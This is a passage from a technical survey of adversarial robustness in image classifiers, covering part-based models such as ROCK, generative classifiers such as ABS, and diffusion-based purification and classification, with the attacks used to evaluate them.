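4. It checks rules that people wrote about which parts should touch. A bird's torso, for example, should touch its head and its legs.
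5. It scores the class by how confident the network is about the parts that touch as they should. The class with the highest score wins.

The score for class $c$ is

$$S_c = \frac{\sum_r N_r\, m_r\, P_r}{\sum_r N_r}$$

Here $m_r$ is 1 if the two parts in rule $r$ touch and 0 if they don't, $P_r$ is the network's confidence summed over both patches, and $N_r$ is how often the link occurs in the training images. People supply the rules, whose weights come from the data.

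As an invented example, suppose a bird has two rules. The head touches the torso in 800 training images, and a wing touches the torso in 200. If the confidences are 90 and 60, the score is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84. If an attack breaks the link between head and torso, the score falls to 12, and any class that scores more than 12 wins. An attacker therefore doesn't need to defeat every rule. Mislabelling a strip of cells across the neck as background would be enough to break the head-torso rule, which has the most weight.

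### ROCK under attack

The standard image collections have no part labels, so Li and colleagues adapted two smaller ones. One has 8,609 images in 10 classes. The other has 20,509 images in 125 classes and comes from PartImageNet. PartImageNet contains about 24,000 ImageNet pictures, mostly of animals, with their parts outlined. The table compares ROCK with an ordinary classifier that has nearly the same layers as ROCK's segmentation network. The attack is AutoAttack, adapted for ROCK.

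| Training | Classes | Largest change | Unaltered images, ordinary → ROCK | Under attack, ordinary → ROCK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 1/255 | 80.0% → 80.7% | 3.9% → 23.3% |
| Standard | 10 | 2/255 | 80.0% → 80.7% | 0.0% → 5.7% |
| Standard | 125 | 1/255 | 66.3% → 66.7% | 4.8% → 9.2% |
| Adversarial, basic recipe | 10 | 8/255 | 70.4% → 71.5% | 25.5% → 26.8% |
| Adversarial, basic recipe | 125 | 8/255 | 50.9% → 51.6% | 10.4% → 11.8% |
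| Adversarial, most elaborate recipe | 10 | 8/255 | 72.4% → 73.4% | 25.1% → 31.7% |
| Adversarial, most elaborate recipe | 125 | 8/255 | 53.5% → 54.5% | 9.7% → 17.3% |

Without adversarial training, ROCK has almost no robustness left at 2/255, half the usual limit for ImageNet. When it is trained adversarially, it beats the ordinary classifier by just over one point with the basic recipe and about seven with the most elaborate one.

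The reliability of these figures depends on the attacks. The check on whether two parts touch has no gradient, so an ordinary attack cannot calculate how changes to the pixels affect the score. The team wrote five attacks to get around this. Four target only the segmentation, pushing the cells towards random labels, another image's labels or background, or away from the correct labels. The fifth uses the gradient of the final score, so it attacks the segmentation and the judgement together, but it skips the check on whether parts touch.

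The fifth attack was the strongest after adversarial training. With one recipe, on ten classes at 8/255, it lowered accuracy to 32.6%, while the best attack on the segmentation alone lowered it only to 43.0%. This is partly because ROCK was trained against the random-label attack and not against the fifth. An attack that also used a smooth approximation of the touching check, or was designed to open gaps between parts, might lower accuracy further.

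The team also ran attacks that use only the system's outputs. One, SPSA, estimates the slope of the final score from many small random changes to the image. On ten classes with standard training, doubling the limit from 4/255 to 8/255 lowered the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 34.7% to 10.8%, but ROCK's only from 60.5% to 52.3%. The estimated slope was probably a poor guide to ROCK's score, which jumps whenever a link breaks. RayS, an attack that uses only the final label, lowered ROCK's accuracy to 22.5% at 4/255. White-box attacks did far more damage at 2/255. In *PartImageNet++ Dataset*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), who include two of ROCK's designers, acknowledge that the step without a gradient may have made ROCK seem more robust than it is.

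This uncertainty matters most for the rules. With ten classes and perturbations of up to 1/255, the ordinary classifier kept 5.4% accuracy under projected gradient descent. Labelling regions by whole object raised this to 14.4%, labelling them by part raised it to 19.4%, and adding the weighted rules raised it to 28.2%. The rules seem to help more than the switch from objects to parts, but they are applied in the step that the attacks could not follow. They also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 84.8% to 80.7%.

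In the 125-class version, all four-legged animals share one set of rules, so an attack that relabels a leopard's head and body as a tiger's breaks no rule.

Another experiment suggests that much of the benefit does not require human knowledge of parts. For 45 classes, a program divided the objects into regions without human part labels. The regions had no names, so the team derived the rules from the data, keeping any link found in at least 90% of a class's images. Against attacks at 1/255, this version was 19.6% accurate, compared with 22.6% for ROCK with human labels and 7.3% for the ordinary classifier. It was less accurate than both on unaltered images, and the team had chosen classes for which the automatic regions looked reasonable.

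### Training the segmenter and classifier together

In *Part-Based Models Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Sitawarin, Pongmala and colleagues (2022) dropped the hand-written rules. Their segmentation network produces a map of the parts, and a very small second network predicts the class from that map alone. In one version, the second network receives each part's map shrunk to 4 × 4 cells. In the other, it receives five numbers per part: the confidence, the two coordinates of the centre, the height and the width.

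Both networks train together on altered images, with the loss

$$L = (1-c)\,L_{\text{class}} + c\,L_{\text{parts}}$$

where $L_{\text{class}}$ measures errors in the final label, $L_{\text{parts}}$ measures errors in the part map, and $c$ sets the balance. Every step has a usable gradient, so an attack can follow the loss from the label back to the pixels.

The table compares the five-number version with an ordinary ResNet-50 of nearly the same size, also adversarially trained. "Balanced" training gives more weight to accuracy on unaltered images. The attack is AutoAttack at 8/255.

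| Task | Training | Unaltered images, ordinary → part-based | Under attack, ordinary → part-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 broad classes from PartImageNet | Standard adversarial | 74.7% → 86.5% | 37.7% → 39.2% |
| Person or vehicle | Standard adversarial | 79.5% → 94.2% | 68.4% → 69.9% |
| 5 common classes | Standard adversarial | 47.1% → 52.2% | 37.8% → 38.5% |
| 11 broad classes from PartImageNet | Balanced | 90.6% → 90.8% | 7.7% → 24.1% |
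| Person or vehicle | Balanced | 96.7% → 97.1% | 52.5% → 63.0% |
| 5 common classes | Balanced | 80.2% → 88.5% | 12.6% → 29.5% |

The large gains in robustness came with balanced training, where the ordinary classifier had lost most of its robustness on two of the three tasks. With standard adversarial training, robust accuracy rose by at most 1.5 points in this comparison, and the main gain was on unaltered images. Parts therefore seem to reduce the trade-off between the two kinds of accuracy more than they raise the highest robust accuracy a network can reach. Without adversarial training, the part-based networks correctly classified about 95% of unaltered images and none of the attacked images.

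These figures are more trustworthy than ROCK's. The team also tried attacks aimed at the segmentation network, including one that first pushed the part map towards another class and then attacked the final label, but none did better than AutoAttack. As the limit rose to 32/255, accuracy fell to below 2% on all three tasks, as expected if nothing is masking the gradient.

To separate the effect of the part labels from that of the design, Sitawarin and colleagues trained the same networks without the labels, on the 11 broad classes:

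| Classifier | Part labels | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | – | 74.7% | 37.7% |
| 4 × 4 version | no | 76.9% | 39.6% |
| 4 × 4 version | yes | 85.6% | 39.4% |
| Five-number version | no | 78.1% | 39.9% |
| Five-number version | yes | 86.5% | 39.2% |

The labels raised accuracy on unaltered images by more than eight points but did not improve robust accuracy. The small gain in robustness came from the design. The team did not repeat this comparison for balanced training, so the labels may have contributed more there.

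The arrangement of the parts is central to Biederman's theory, but both accuracies stayed the same when the team reduced each part's map to a single number, which discards its position. A classifier of this kind could not distinguish a cup from a pail if they had the same parts. That distinction isn't needed here because every part label belongs to one class, so when the segmentation network labels a region "bird wing", the label already implies the class "bird".

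This is also why an attacker did not have to defeat each part separately. In the team's examples, successful attacks left the outlines of the parts correct but changed most of their labels to a wrong class's labels. One network produces all the labels, so one alteration can change them together. The octagon detectors in KEMLP are at least separate networks.

### Part labels for all of ImageNet

PartImageNet++ extends part labels to all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 100 images per class and 406,364 outlined parts in total. Li and colleagues kept the existing labels for 90 classes and commissioned new ones for the other 910. Fifty annotators spent about 8,000 hours on the work, or roughly five minutes for each newly labelled image.

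Deciding what counts as a part was difficult. The team consulted Wikidata, a public database, which lists a hammer's parts as handle, striker and hammerhead. Where Wikidata was unclear, they asked volunteers which parts mattered to them. A flatworm has no obvious parts, so the whole animal counts as one part. About 46% of the images have only one or two outlined parts, so there is little to learn from them about how parts are arranged.

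People had labelled the parts in less than a tenth of ImageNet's training images, so the team trained a segmentation network on those images and used it to label the parts in the rest. They ruled out any part name that did not belong to the image's known class, such as a radio's button in a picture of a cat, but this filter added only 0.3 points of robust accuracy at 4/255. The machine-made labels were essential, though. A classifier that used only the human part labels had a robust accuracy of 33.0%, compared with 38.1% when it used no part labels, perhaps because it overfitted the few labelled images.

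The classifier itself is an ordinary ResNet-50. During adversarial training, small side branches try to predict the part map from three of its internal layers, at resolutions of 7 × 7, 14 × 14 and 28 × 28, and their errors add to the loss. The team then removes the branches. The finished classifier has no segmentation step or rules, and runs as fast as before. The table gives its accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet test images, with every attack run by AutoAttack:

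| Test | No part labels | Part labels |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 67.1% | 67.8% |
| Changes up to 4/255 per pixel value | 38.1% | 39.1% |
| Changes up to 8/255 per pixel value | 12.6% | 13.6% |
| L2 distance up to 2 | 21.6% | 24.3% |

A gain of one point is about the size of the sampling error in each figure. But both classifiers were tested on the same images, which makes the difference between them more reliable than either figure alone, and the same classifier did better in every test. The gain is therefore probably real, though small.

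The gain also depends on the design. Supervising only one or two layers, or removing the connections between the branches, gave robust accuracies of 36.9% to 37.1% at 4/255, which is worse than using no part labels. Using outlines of whole objects instead of parts gave 37.3%, which is some evidence that parts carry useful information that object outlines lack. However, in the smaller experiments of Sitawarin and colleagues, whole-object outlines reached 39.2% under attack, almost the same as parts.

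### Whether the labels are worth their cost

If robustness is the only goal, 8,000 hours of work is a lot for one point on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues' larger network reached 71.0% at the same limit without part labels, though it used far more images and computation. More images can also help at small scale. When Sitawarin and colleagues doubled their training set to 40,000 images, the ordinary classifier's robust accuracy rose from 37.7% to 41.9%. This gain was larger than the one from the part-based design at the original size, and the extra images needed only class labels.

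Part labels can be produced with less manual work. In the same study, labelling a tenth of the images by hand and the rest by program gave almost the same results as labelling all of them by hand. On the 11 broad classes, marking only the centre of each part lowered accuracy by three points on unaltered images and did not lower it under attack. On the five common classes, it lowered accuracy by about 14 points on unaltered images and one point under attack. Li and colleagues found that two general segmentation models from 2023 could not reliably find and name parts, but newer ones may do better. Part labels also have other uses, such as improving object segmentation.

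### Extra supervision or a different boundary

The ImageNet experiment shows that part labels can move the decision boundary, at least slightly. The two classifiers have the same structure, so any difference in their answers comes from the parameters they learned. It is less clear that the boundary moves towards the one people use. Li and colleagues measured how far classifiers and people make mistakes on the same distorted images, beyond what chance would produce. Adversarial training alone raised this measure from 0.195 to 0.252, and adding part labels raised it to 0.261.

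Tests that set shape against texture show a larger effect. Li and colleagues gave pictures of people the texture of a dog and had classifiers label each one "person" or "dog". An ordinary network labelled 22.8% of them "person" and ROCK labelled 45.9% that way, whereas humans usually classify by shape. On a similar test with 11 classes, Sitawarin and colleagues found a smaller gain, from 40.6% to 45.7%. Using parts seems to make classifiers rely more on shape, although the successful attacks on part-based networks changed the labels but not the shapes.

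None of the three teams reports a test with a sticker or patch that covers only one part of the object. That would be the fairest test of the original hope, because the attacker could not alter every part directly.

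## Using a generative model of images as the prior

Part labels describe a few regions of each object. A generative model, which learns how probable different images are, could supply a much fuller description. If a classifier had good models of what dogs and cats look like, adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a dog should not make it answer "cat", because the altered picture would still match the dog model far better than the cat model. The idea worked fairly well on handwritten digits. On photographs, the best-known defence of this kind lost much of its reported robustness when other researchers attacked it properly. Classifiers built directly from image models look more promising, but their best results still come from their designers' own tests.

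### From images to labels with Bayes' rule

An ordinary classifier learns $p(y\mid x)$, the probability of a label $y$ given an image $x$. Its training rewards it only for separating the classes, so it can use any pattern that does this. A generative classifier instead learns $p(x\mid y)$, which is how probable the image is among all images of class $y$. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each label:

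$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_c p(x\mid c)\,p(c)}$$

The term $p(y)$ is how common class $y$ is. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and a picture has a probability of 0.008 under the cat model and 0.002 under the dog model. (Real values are far smaller.) The probability of "cat" is then 0.008/(0.008 + 0.002), or 80%.

Bayes' rule alone does not reject meaningless images. A picture of static might have a probability of $10^{-9}$ under the cat model and $10^{-12}$ under the dog model. Both models fit it badly, but the rule only compares them, so the answer is "cat" with 99.9% confidence. The designer has to add something that accounts for how poorly both models fit.

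### One model for each digit

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, built a generative classifier called ABS, short for "analysis by synthesis". For each of the ten digits, they trained a variational autoencoder, which includes a network that draws images from a short list of numbers. To classify an image, the program looks for the closest imitation that each of the ten networks can draw. It tries 8,000 random lists per network and improves the best one with 50 steps of gradient descent. Leaving out a constant, the score for class $c$ is

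$$\ell_c(x)=\max_z\left[-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert G_c(z)-x\rVert^2-K(z)\right]$$

where $G_c(z)$ is the image that the network for class $c$ draws from the list $z$, $\sigma$ sets the cost of a mismatch, and $K(z)$ penalises unusual lists. To deal with static, the team added a small constant to every class's likelihood before comparing them. With a constant of $10^{-6}$, the picture in the example above would still be a cat with a probability of 80%, but the static would get 50% for each class.

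Simple geometry explains why this method should resist small changes. Suppose an image's closest imitation among the 3s is at a distance of 4, and its closest among the 5s is at a distance of 7. Changing the image by a distance $r$ can increase the first distance by at most $r$ and reduce the second by at most $r$, so no change shorter than 1.5 can make the 5 a better match. This is true however erratic the networks are, provided the search finds the closest imitation. A fuller version of the argument, which includes the penalty, gave an average guaranteed distance of 0.69 on the test digits.

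Schott and colleagues then ran many attacks and recorded how large a change each classifier withstood before it failed on half of the digits:

| Classifier | L2 distance | Largest change per pixel value | Number of pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.1 | 0.08 | 9 |
| Ordinary network, pixels rounded to black or white | 0.9 | 0.34 | 11 |
| Adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues | 1.4 | 0.34 | 4 |
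| ABS | 2.3 | 0.23 | 22 |
| Binary ABS, pixels rounded to black or white | 1.3 | 0.44 | 36 |

Adversarial training protected well against the kind of change used in training, but an attacker who changed only a few pixels could fool the adversarially trained network more easily than the undefended one. ABS was not trained against a particular attack, and its adversarial examples often looked like something between two digits. Still, neither version of ABS did best on all three measures. Much of Binary ABS's resistance to changes in every pixel came from the rounding, since an ordinary network with rounding reached 0.34.

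The search for the best imitation leaves attackers without a usable gradient, and Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this might favour ABS. To compensate, they estimated gradients numerically, used attacks that need only the final label, and designed an attack that moves a digit towards another class's closest imitation. Using several attacks proved important because the adversarially trained network appeared to withstand an L2 distance of 4.8 under a standard gradient attack, but only 1.4 under a label-only attack.

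ABS had two weaknesses that were apparent even without a stronger attack. When Tramèr and colleagues altered images so that people saw a different digit, ABS often still gave the original answer. A preliminary version for CIFAR-10 also classified only 54% of unaltered images correctly, so photographs needed a much better image model.

### Cleaning an image before classifying it

Diffusion models became that better image model. Training adds random noise to pictures and teaches a network to predict the noise. To generate a picture, the network starts from pure noise and gradually removes it. The leading adversarially trained networks also use diffusion models, but only during training, to generate extra images or, in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, to provide internal representations to imitate. The finished classifier contains no diffusion model, so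 it runs at normal speed and standard attacks can test it. The defences below run a diffusion model on every image they classify, which makes them slower and much harder to test.

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the best known of these, DiffPure. It works in three steps:

1. The program adds random noise to the image, whether or not anyone has attacked it.
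2. A diffusion model removes the noise in many small steps (about 100 for CIFAR-10), each with a little fresh randomness.
3. An ordinary classifier labels the cleaned image.

The first step computes

$$x' = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the amount of noise grows. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much removes details that the classifier needs. The best amount depended on the attack. It was smallest for changes limited per pixel value and largest for an attack that slightly bends the image.

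Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images steadily more alike. They concluded that noise hides the attack, but their theorem does not give the amount of noise needed. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure's noise has a standard deviation of about 43/255, five times the attacker's limit of 8/255. But an attack that changes all 3,072 values by 8/255 moves the image by 1.7 in a single direction, while the noise typically moves it by only 0.17 along any one direction. The noise therefore cannot hide the attack by itself, and the defence works only if the diffusion model removes the attacker's pattern together with the noise.

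DiffPure's first results were strong. Under AutoAttack, it had a robust accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, while the best adversarially trained network of the same design scored 65.2% without extra training data. On ImageNet at 4/255, it scored 41% to 44%, depending on the classifier. It also worked against attacks it had not been prepared for. With one classifier, it kept 55% accuracy against the bending attack, compared with 5% for a network adversarially trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel value.

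An early hint of a problem was that robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9% when Nie and colleagues made the denoising steps deterministic, even though accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly.

### What better attacks found

An attack on DiffPure must follow the gradient back through every denoising step, and storing those steps takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues saved memory by recomputing the gradient with a numerical equation solver, whose errors can mislead an attack. *DiffAttack* (2023) adds that the long chain of steps and the random noise can mask the gradient.

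Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, approximated the denoising with fewer steps, so that they could compute the gradient through it directly. They also replaced AutoAttack with projected gradient descent, averaging the gradient over 20 random draws. Both changes mattered, since AutoAttack with the new gradients still left DiffPure at 63.6%. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, and *ADBM* (2024) managed to compute the full gradient, and their results agree closely with Lee and Kim's:

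| Test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, changes up to 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack | 70.6% to 71.3% |
| Lee and Kim, approximate gradient | 46.8% |
| Chen and colleagues, full gradient | 44.5% |
| *ADBM*, full gradient | 45.8% |

DiffPure therefore offers about as much protection as the network that Mądry and colleagues trained in 2017.

A similar purifier called GDMP fell further, from 75.6% to 24.1%. Its designers had used BPDA, a shortcut that runs the purifier normally but computes the gradient as if the purifier had left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why this works well for blurring or JPEG compression but poorly for diffusion models. Blurring changes an image only a little, whereas a diffusion purifier changes even clean images substantially, so the shortcut points the attack in the wrong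 direction.

### How much depends on chance

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, tested whether DiffPure's remaining robustness comes from removing attacks or from being unpredictable. They compared two purifiers. One used random numbers both to add noise and to remove it, and the other used them only to add noise. When the attacker knew the exact random numbers used to add noise, the purifier with no other randomness lost almost all its robustness, while the other kept a significant part. The purifier that used randomness in both stages lost most of its remaining robustness once the attacker knew the numbers from both.

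An attacker would not normally know these numbers, so this doesn't measure the protection in ordinary use. But it shows that for almost any single run of the purifier, a small change exists that gets through. The attacker has difficulty finding one change that works for many runs. Liu and colleagues improved the purifiers by training the diffusion model on adversarial changes, although this loses some of the original appeal of not needing attacks in training.

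Averaging the gradient over random draws may also make an attack weaker than it could be. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that the average mixes directions that work for different runs and may not work for any of them, so they attack a selected set of vulnerable runs instead. They also criticise tests that submit each altered image only once. If an image fools the classifier in 30% of runs, a single test will probably count it as a failed attack, but an attacker who submits it five times has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

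Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, make the same criticism and report that purification fails when a test accounts for it. They also devised an attack that makes broad, smooth changes instead of fine ones, because these are harder for a denoiser to remove. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduced the accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0% on CIFAR-10. That figure is not comparable with the 45% above, because the attack is limited by a measure of how similar two images look and not by a norm ball. *TARO* also proposes a purifier that is substantially more robust to the same attack, but this result again comes from the purifier's own designers.

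Purifiers have spread to other kinds of input. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) found no published adaptive attack that had broken either of the two main diffusion purifiers for text, which it treats as a gap in the testing. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) studies web pages read by AI agents. On 60 shopping pages, attacks adapted to the defence lowered the robust accuracy of JPEG compression from 40.0% to 8.3% and that of simple added noise from 39.6% to 12.1%. Neither of these lightweight defences contains an image model, and the result suggests that random noise alone gives little protection.

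### Using the diffusion model as the classifier

DiffPure still hands its cleaned image to an ordinary classifier, and Chen and colleagues blamed that classifier for many of the failures. Their alternative uses the diffusion model itself to choose the label. The program adds noise to the image and has the model predict the noise once for each class, with the class name as an extra input. If the picture shows a cat, the prediction should be most accurate when the label is "cat". The errors, averaged over many noise levels, go into Bayes' rule:

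$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{-E_y(x)}}{\sum_c e^{-E_c(x)}},\qquad E_y(x)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[w_t\,\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)-\epsilon\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $x_t$ is the image with noise of level $t$, $\epsilon$ is the added noise, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction of $\epsilon$, and $w_t$ is a weight. The negative error replaces $\log p(x\mid y)$, which is too hard to compute exactly. If the error is 10 for "cat" and 12 for "dog", the probability of "cat" is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%.

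In this simple form, the classifier was 93.6% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images but only 35.9% accurate under attack at 8/255. Chen and colleagues calculated that a perfect diffusion model would score 100%. This result is less encouraging than it sounds because their perfect model stored the test images and only had to find the closest one.

They then added a step that adjusts each pixel value by up to 8/255 to make the image more probable under the diffusion model, before any class comes into it. The table compares the result with DiffPure and with a network adversarially trained against changes per pixel value, on the same 512 images:

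| Classifier | Unaltered images | Changes up to 8/255 | L2 distance up to 0.5 | Bending attack | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | 93.4% | 70.9% | 69.7% | 2.9% | 0.01 |
| DiffPure | 91.0% | 44.5% | 72.7% | 12.9% | 0.60 |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.6% | 35.9% | 77.0% | 93.6% | 9.76 |
| Diffusion classifier with adjustment step | 89.9% | 75.7% | 82.0% | 89.5% | 1.43 |

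The last version is faster because Chen and colleagues trained a modified network that predicts the noise for all ten classes at once. It was tested on only 512 images, so its score of 75.7% could be off by almost four points either way and is not clearly ahead of the RobustBench leaderboard's top score of 73.7%. More strikingly, one classifier resisted three kinds of attack without being trained against any of them.

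The 75.7% is open to doubt because it comes from AutoAttack with BPDA, the shortcut that had overstated GDMP's robustness by about 50 points. Chen and colleagues checked it against the exact gradient, but memory limits allowed this only for a version with one adjustment step instead of five. On that version, the two attacks gave almost the same result, 69.9% and 69.5%. The adjustment step also produced odd results when placed in front of an ordinary classifier. Robust accuracy was 71.7% when each step used one random noise level, but 2.3% when each step averaged over all of them. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the extra randomness smoothing the classifier's response.

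Other results support the classifier. With the less random adjustment step, the diffusion classifier still scored 73.2%. Its gradient hardly varied from run to run, unlike DiffPure's, and averaging over more draws didn't help the attack. When Chen and colleagues trained the modified network in the ordinary way, to separate the classes instead of predicting noise, it classified 82.5% of unaltered test images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%. So the attack can defeat a network of this design, and the robustness depends on training it to model images. This is good evidence for the generative prior, but nobody outside the team seems to have published a retest of the full classifier.

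Results on datasets other than CIFAR-10 come from small samples. On 128 CIFAR-100 images, the diffusion classifier scored 53.1% under attack, compared with 42.7% for the best adversarially trained network. On 256 ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes, its lead was less than two percentage points.

More recent work has focused on other properties of these classifiers. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) compares denoising errors in the same way to study whether such classifiers rely less on accidental clues in the training data. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) replaces the diffusion model with one that builds up a picture from coarse to fine, to reduce computation. It notes that a generative classifier has to compute a likelihood for every class, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of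 classes, reaching 1,000 likelihoods per photograph for all of ImageNet.

### A certificate for diffusion classifiers

A certificate would settle the doubts about attacks, at least for small changes. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) first proved a limit on how fast a diffusion classifier's probabilities can change as the image changes. The limit does not grow with the number of pixels, but it certifies only small changes, with an average L2 distance of 0.156 on CIFAR-10.

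To certify larger distances, they used randomised smoothing, which CARE also uses. This requires a classifier that works on very noisy images, whereas the original diffusion classifier was designed for clean ones. They therefore worked out how to estimate the probability of an already noisy image using only the noise levels above its own. The new classifier was certifiably correct on 82.2% of CIFAR-10 images at a distance of 0.25 and 70.7% at 0.5, each about six points better than the leading earlier method. On ImageNet images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, it reached 38.3% at 0.5, compared with 31.5% for the best earlier method.

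These distances are much shorter than the 1.7 that an attack at 8/255 can cover, so the certificates provide little evidence about the 75.7%. They also take a huge amount of computation, because the program classifies 10,000 noisy copies of each image, with up to 1,000 noise levels and ten classes for each copy. That is up to 100 million runs of the network for one small picture, and Chen and colleagues give a figure of a billion. They reduced the computation about tenfold on CIFAR-10, partly by using the same noise for every class, and about a thousandfold on ImageNet by quickly eliminating unlikely classes.

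### How an image model can fail

A generative classifier can fail if it assigns inaccurate probabilities to images that aren't real photographs, such as adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues tested three older generative classifiers that were 93% to 96% accurate on unaltered images. Two had a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255, and the third had 8.2%. Learning to model images is therefore not enough to make a classifier robust. Even the newer diffusion model had much larger prediction errors on adversarial examples than a perfect model would, so the team added the adjustment step.

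Low probability is also an unreliable sign that an image has been altered. The diffusion model's estimates separated ordinary CIFAR-10 images from blurred or noisy ones, but not reliably from images with artificial fog or frost. An attacker could also look for a change that misleads the classifier while keeping the image probable. Chen and colleagues tried such an attack and found it no stronger than their standard one, though this was a single attempt.

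A purifier can also fail by returning a clean picture of the wrong thing, even when the image hasn't been attacked. On CIFAR-100, whose classes often differ only in small details, a classifier using DiffPure labelled just 39% of unaltered images correctly, probably because the noise DiffPure adds erased those details.

Researchers disagree about whether an attacker can deliberately make a purifier produce an image of another class. Chen and colleagues observed that attacks on DiffPure left traces that survived the cleaning and fooled the classifier behind it, but did not make DiffPure produce an image of another class. Consistent with this, replacing that classifier with a diffusion classifier raised robust accuracy from 53.5% to 69.9% in one of their tests. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also finds that purifiers rarely restore the original image and mostly smooth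 or redirect the attacker's change. Kassis and colleagues, by contrast, argue that attacks act mainly on the diffusion model, steering its output towards images the attacker chooses.

The two accounts may describe different attacks, since Chen and colleagues kept changes within a small norm ball and *DiffBreak* also allows broad changes outside it. If Kassis and colleagues are right, improving the classifier behind the purifier would not be enough, because the purifier would already have given it the wrong image.
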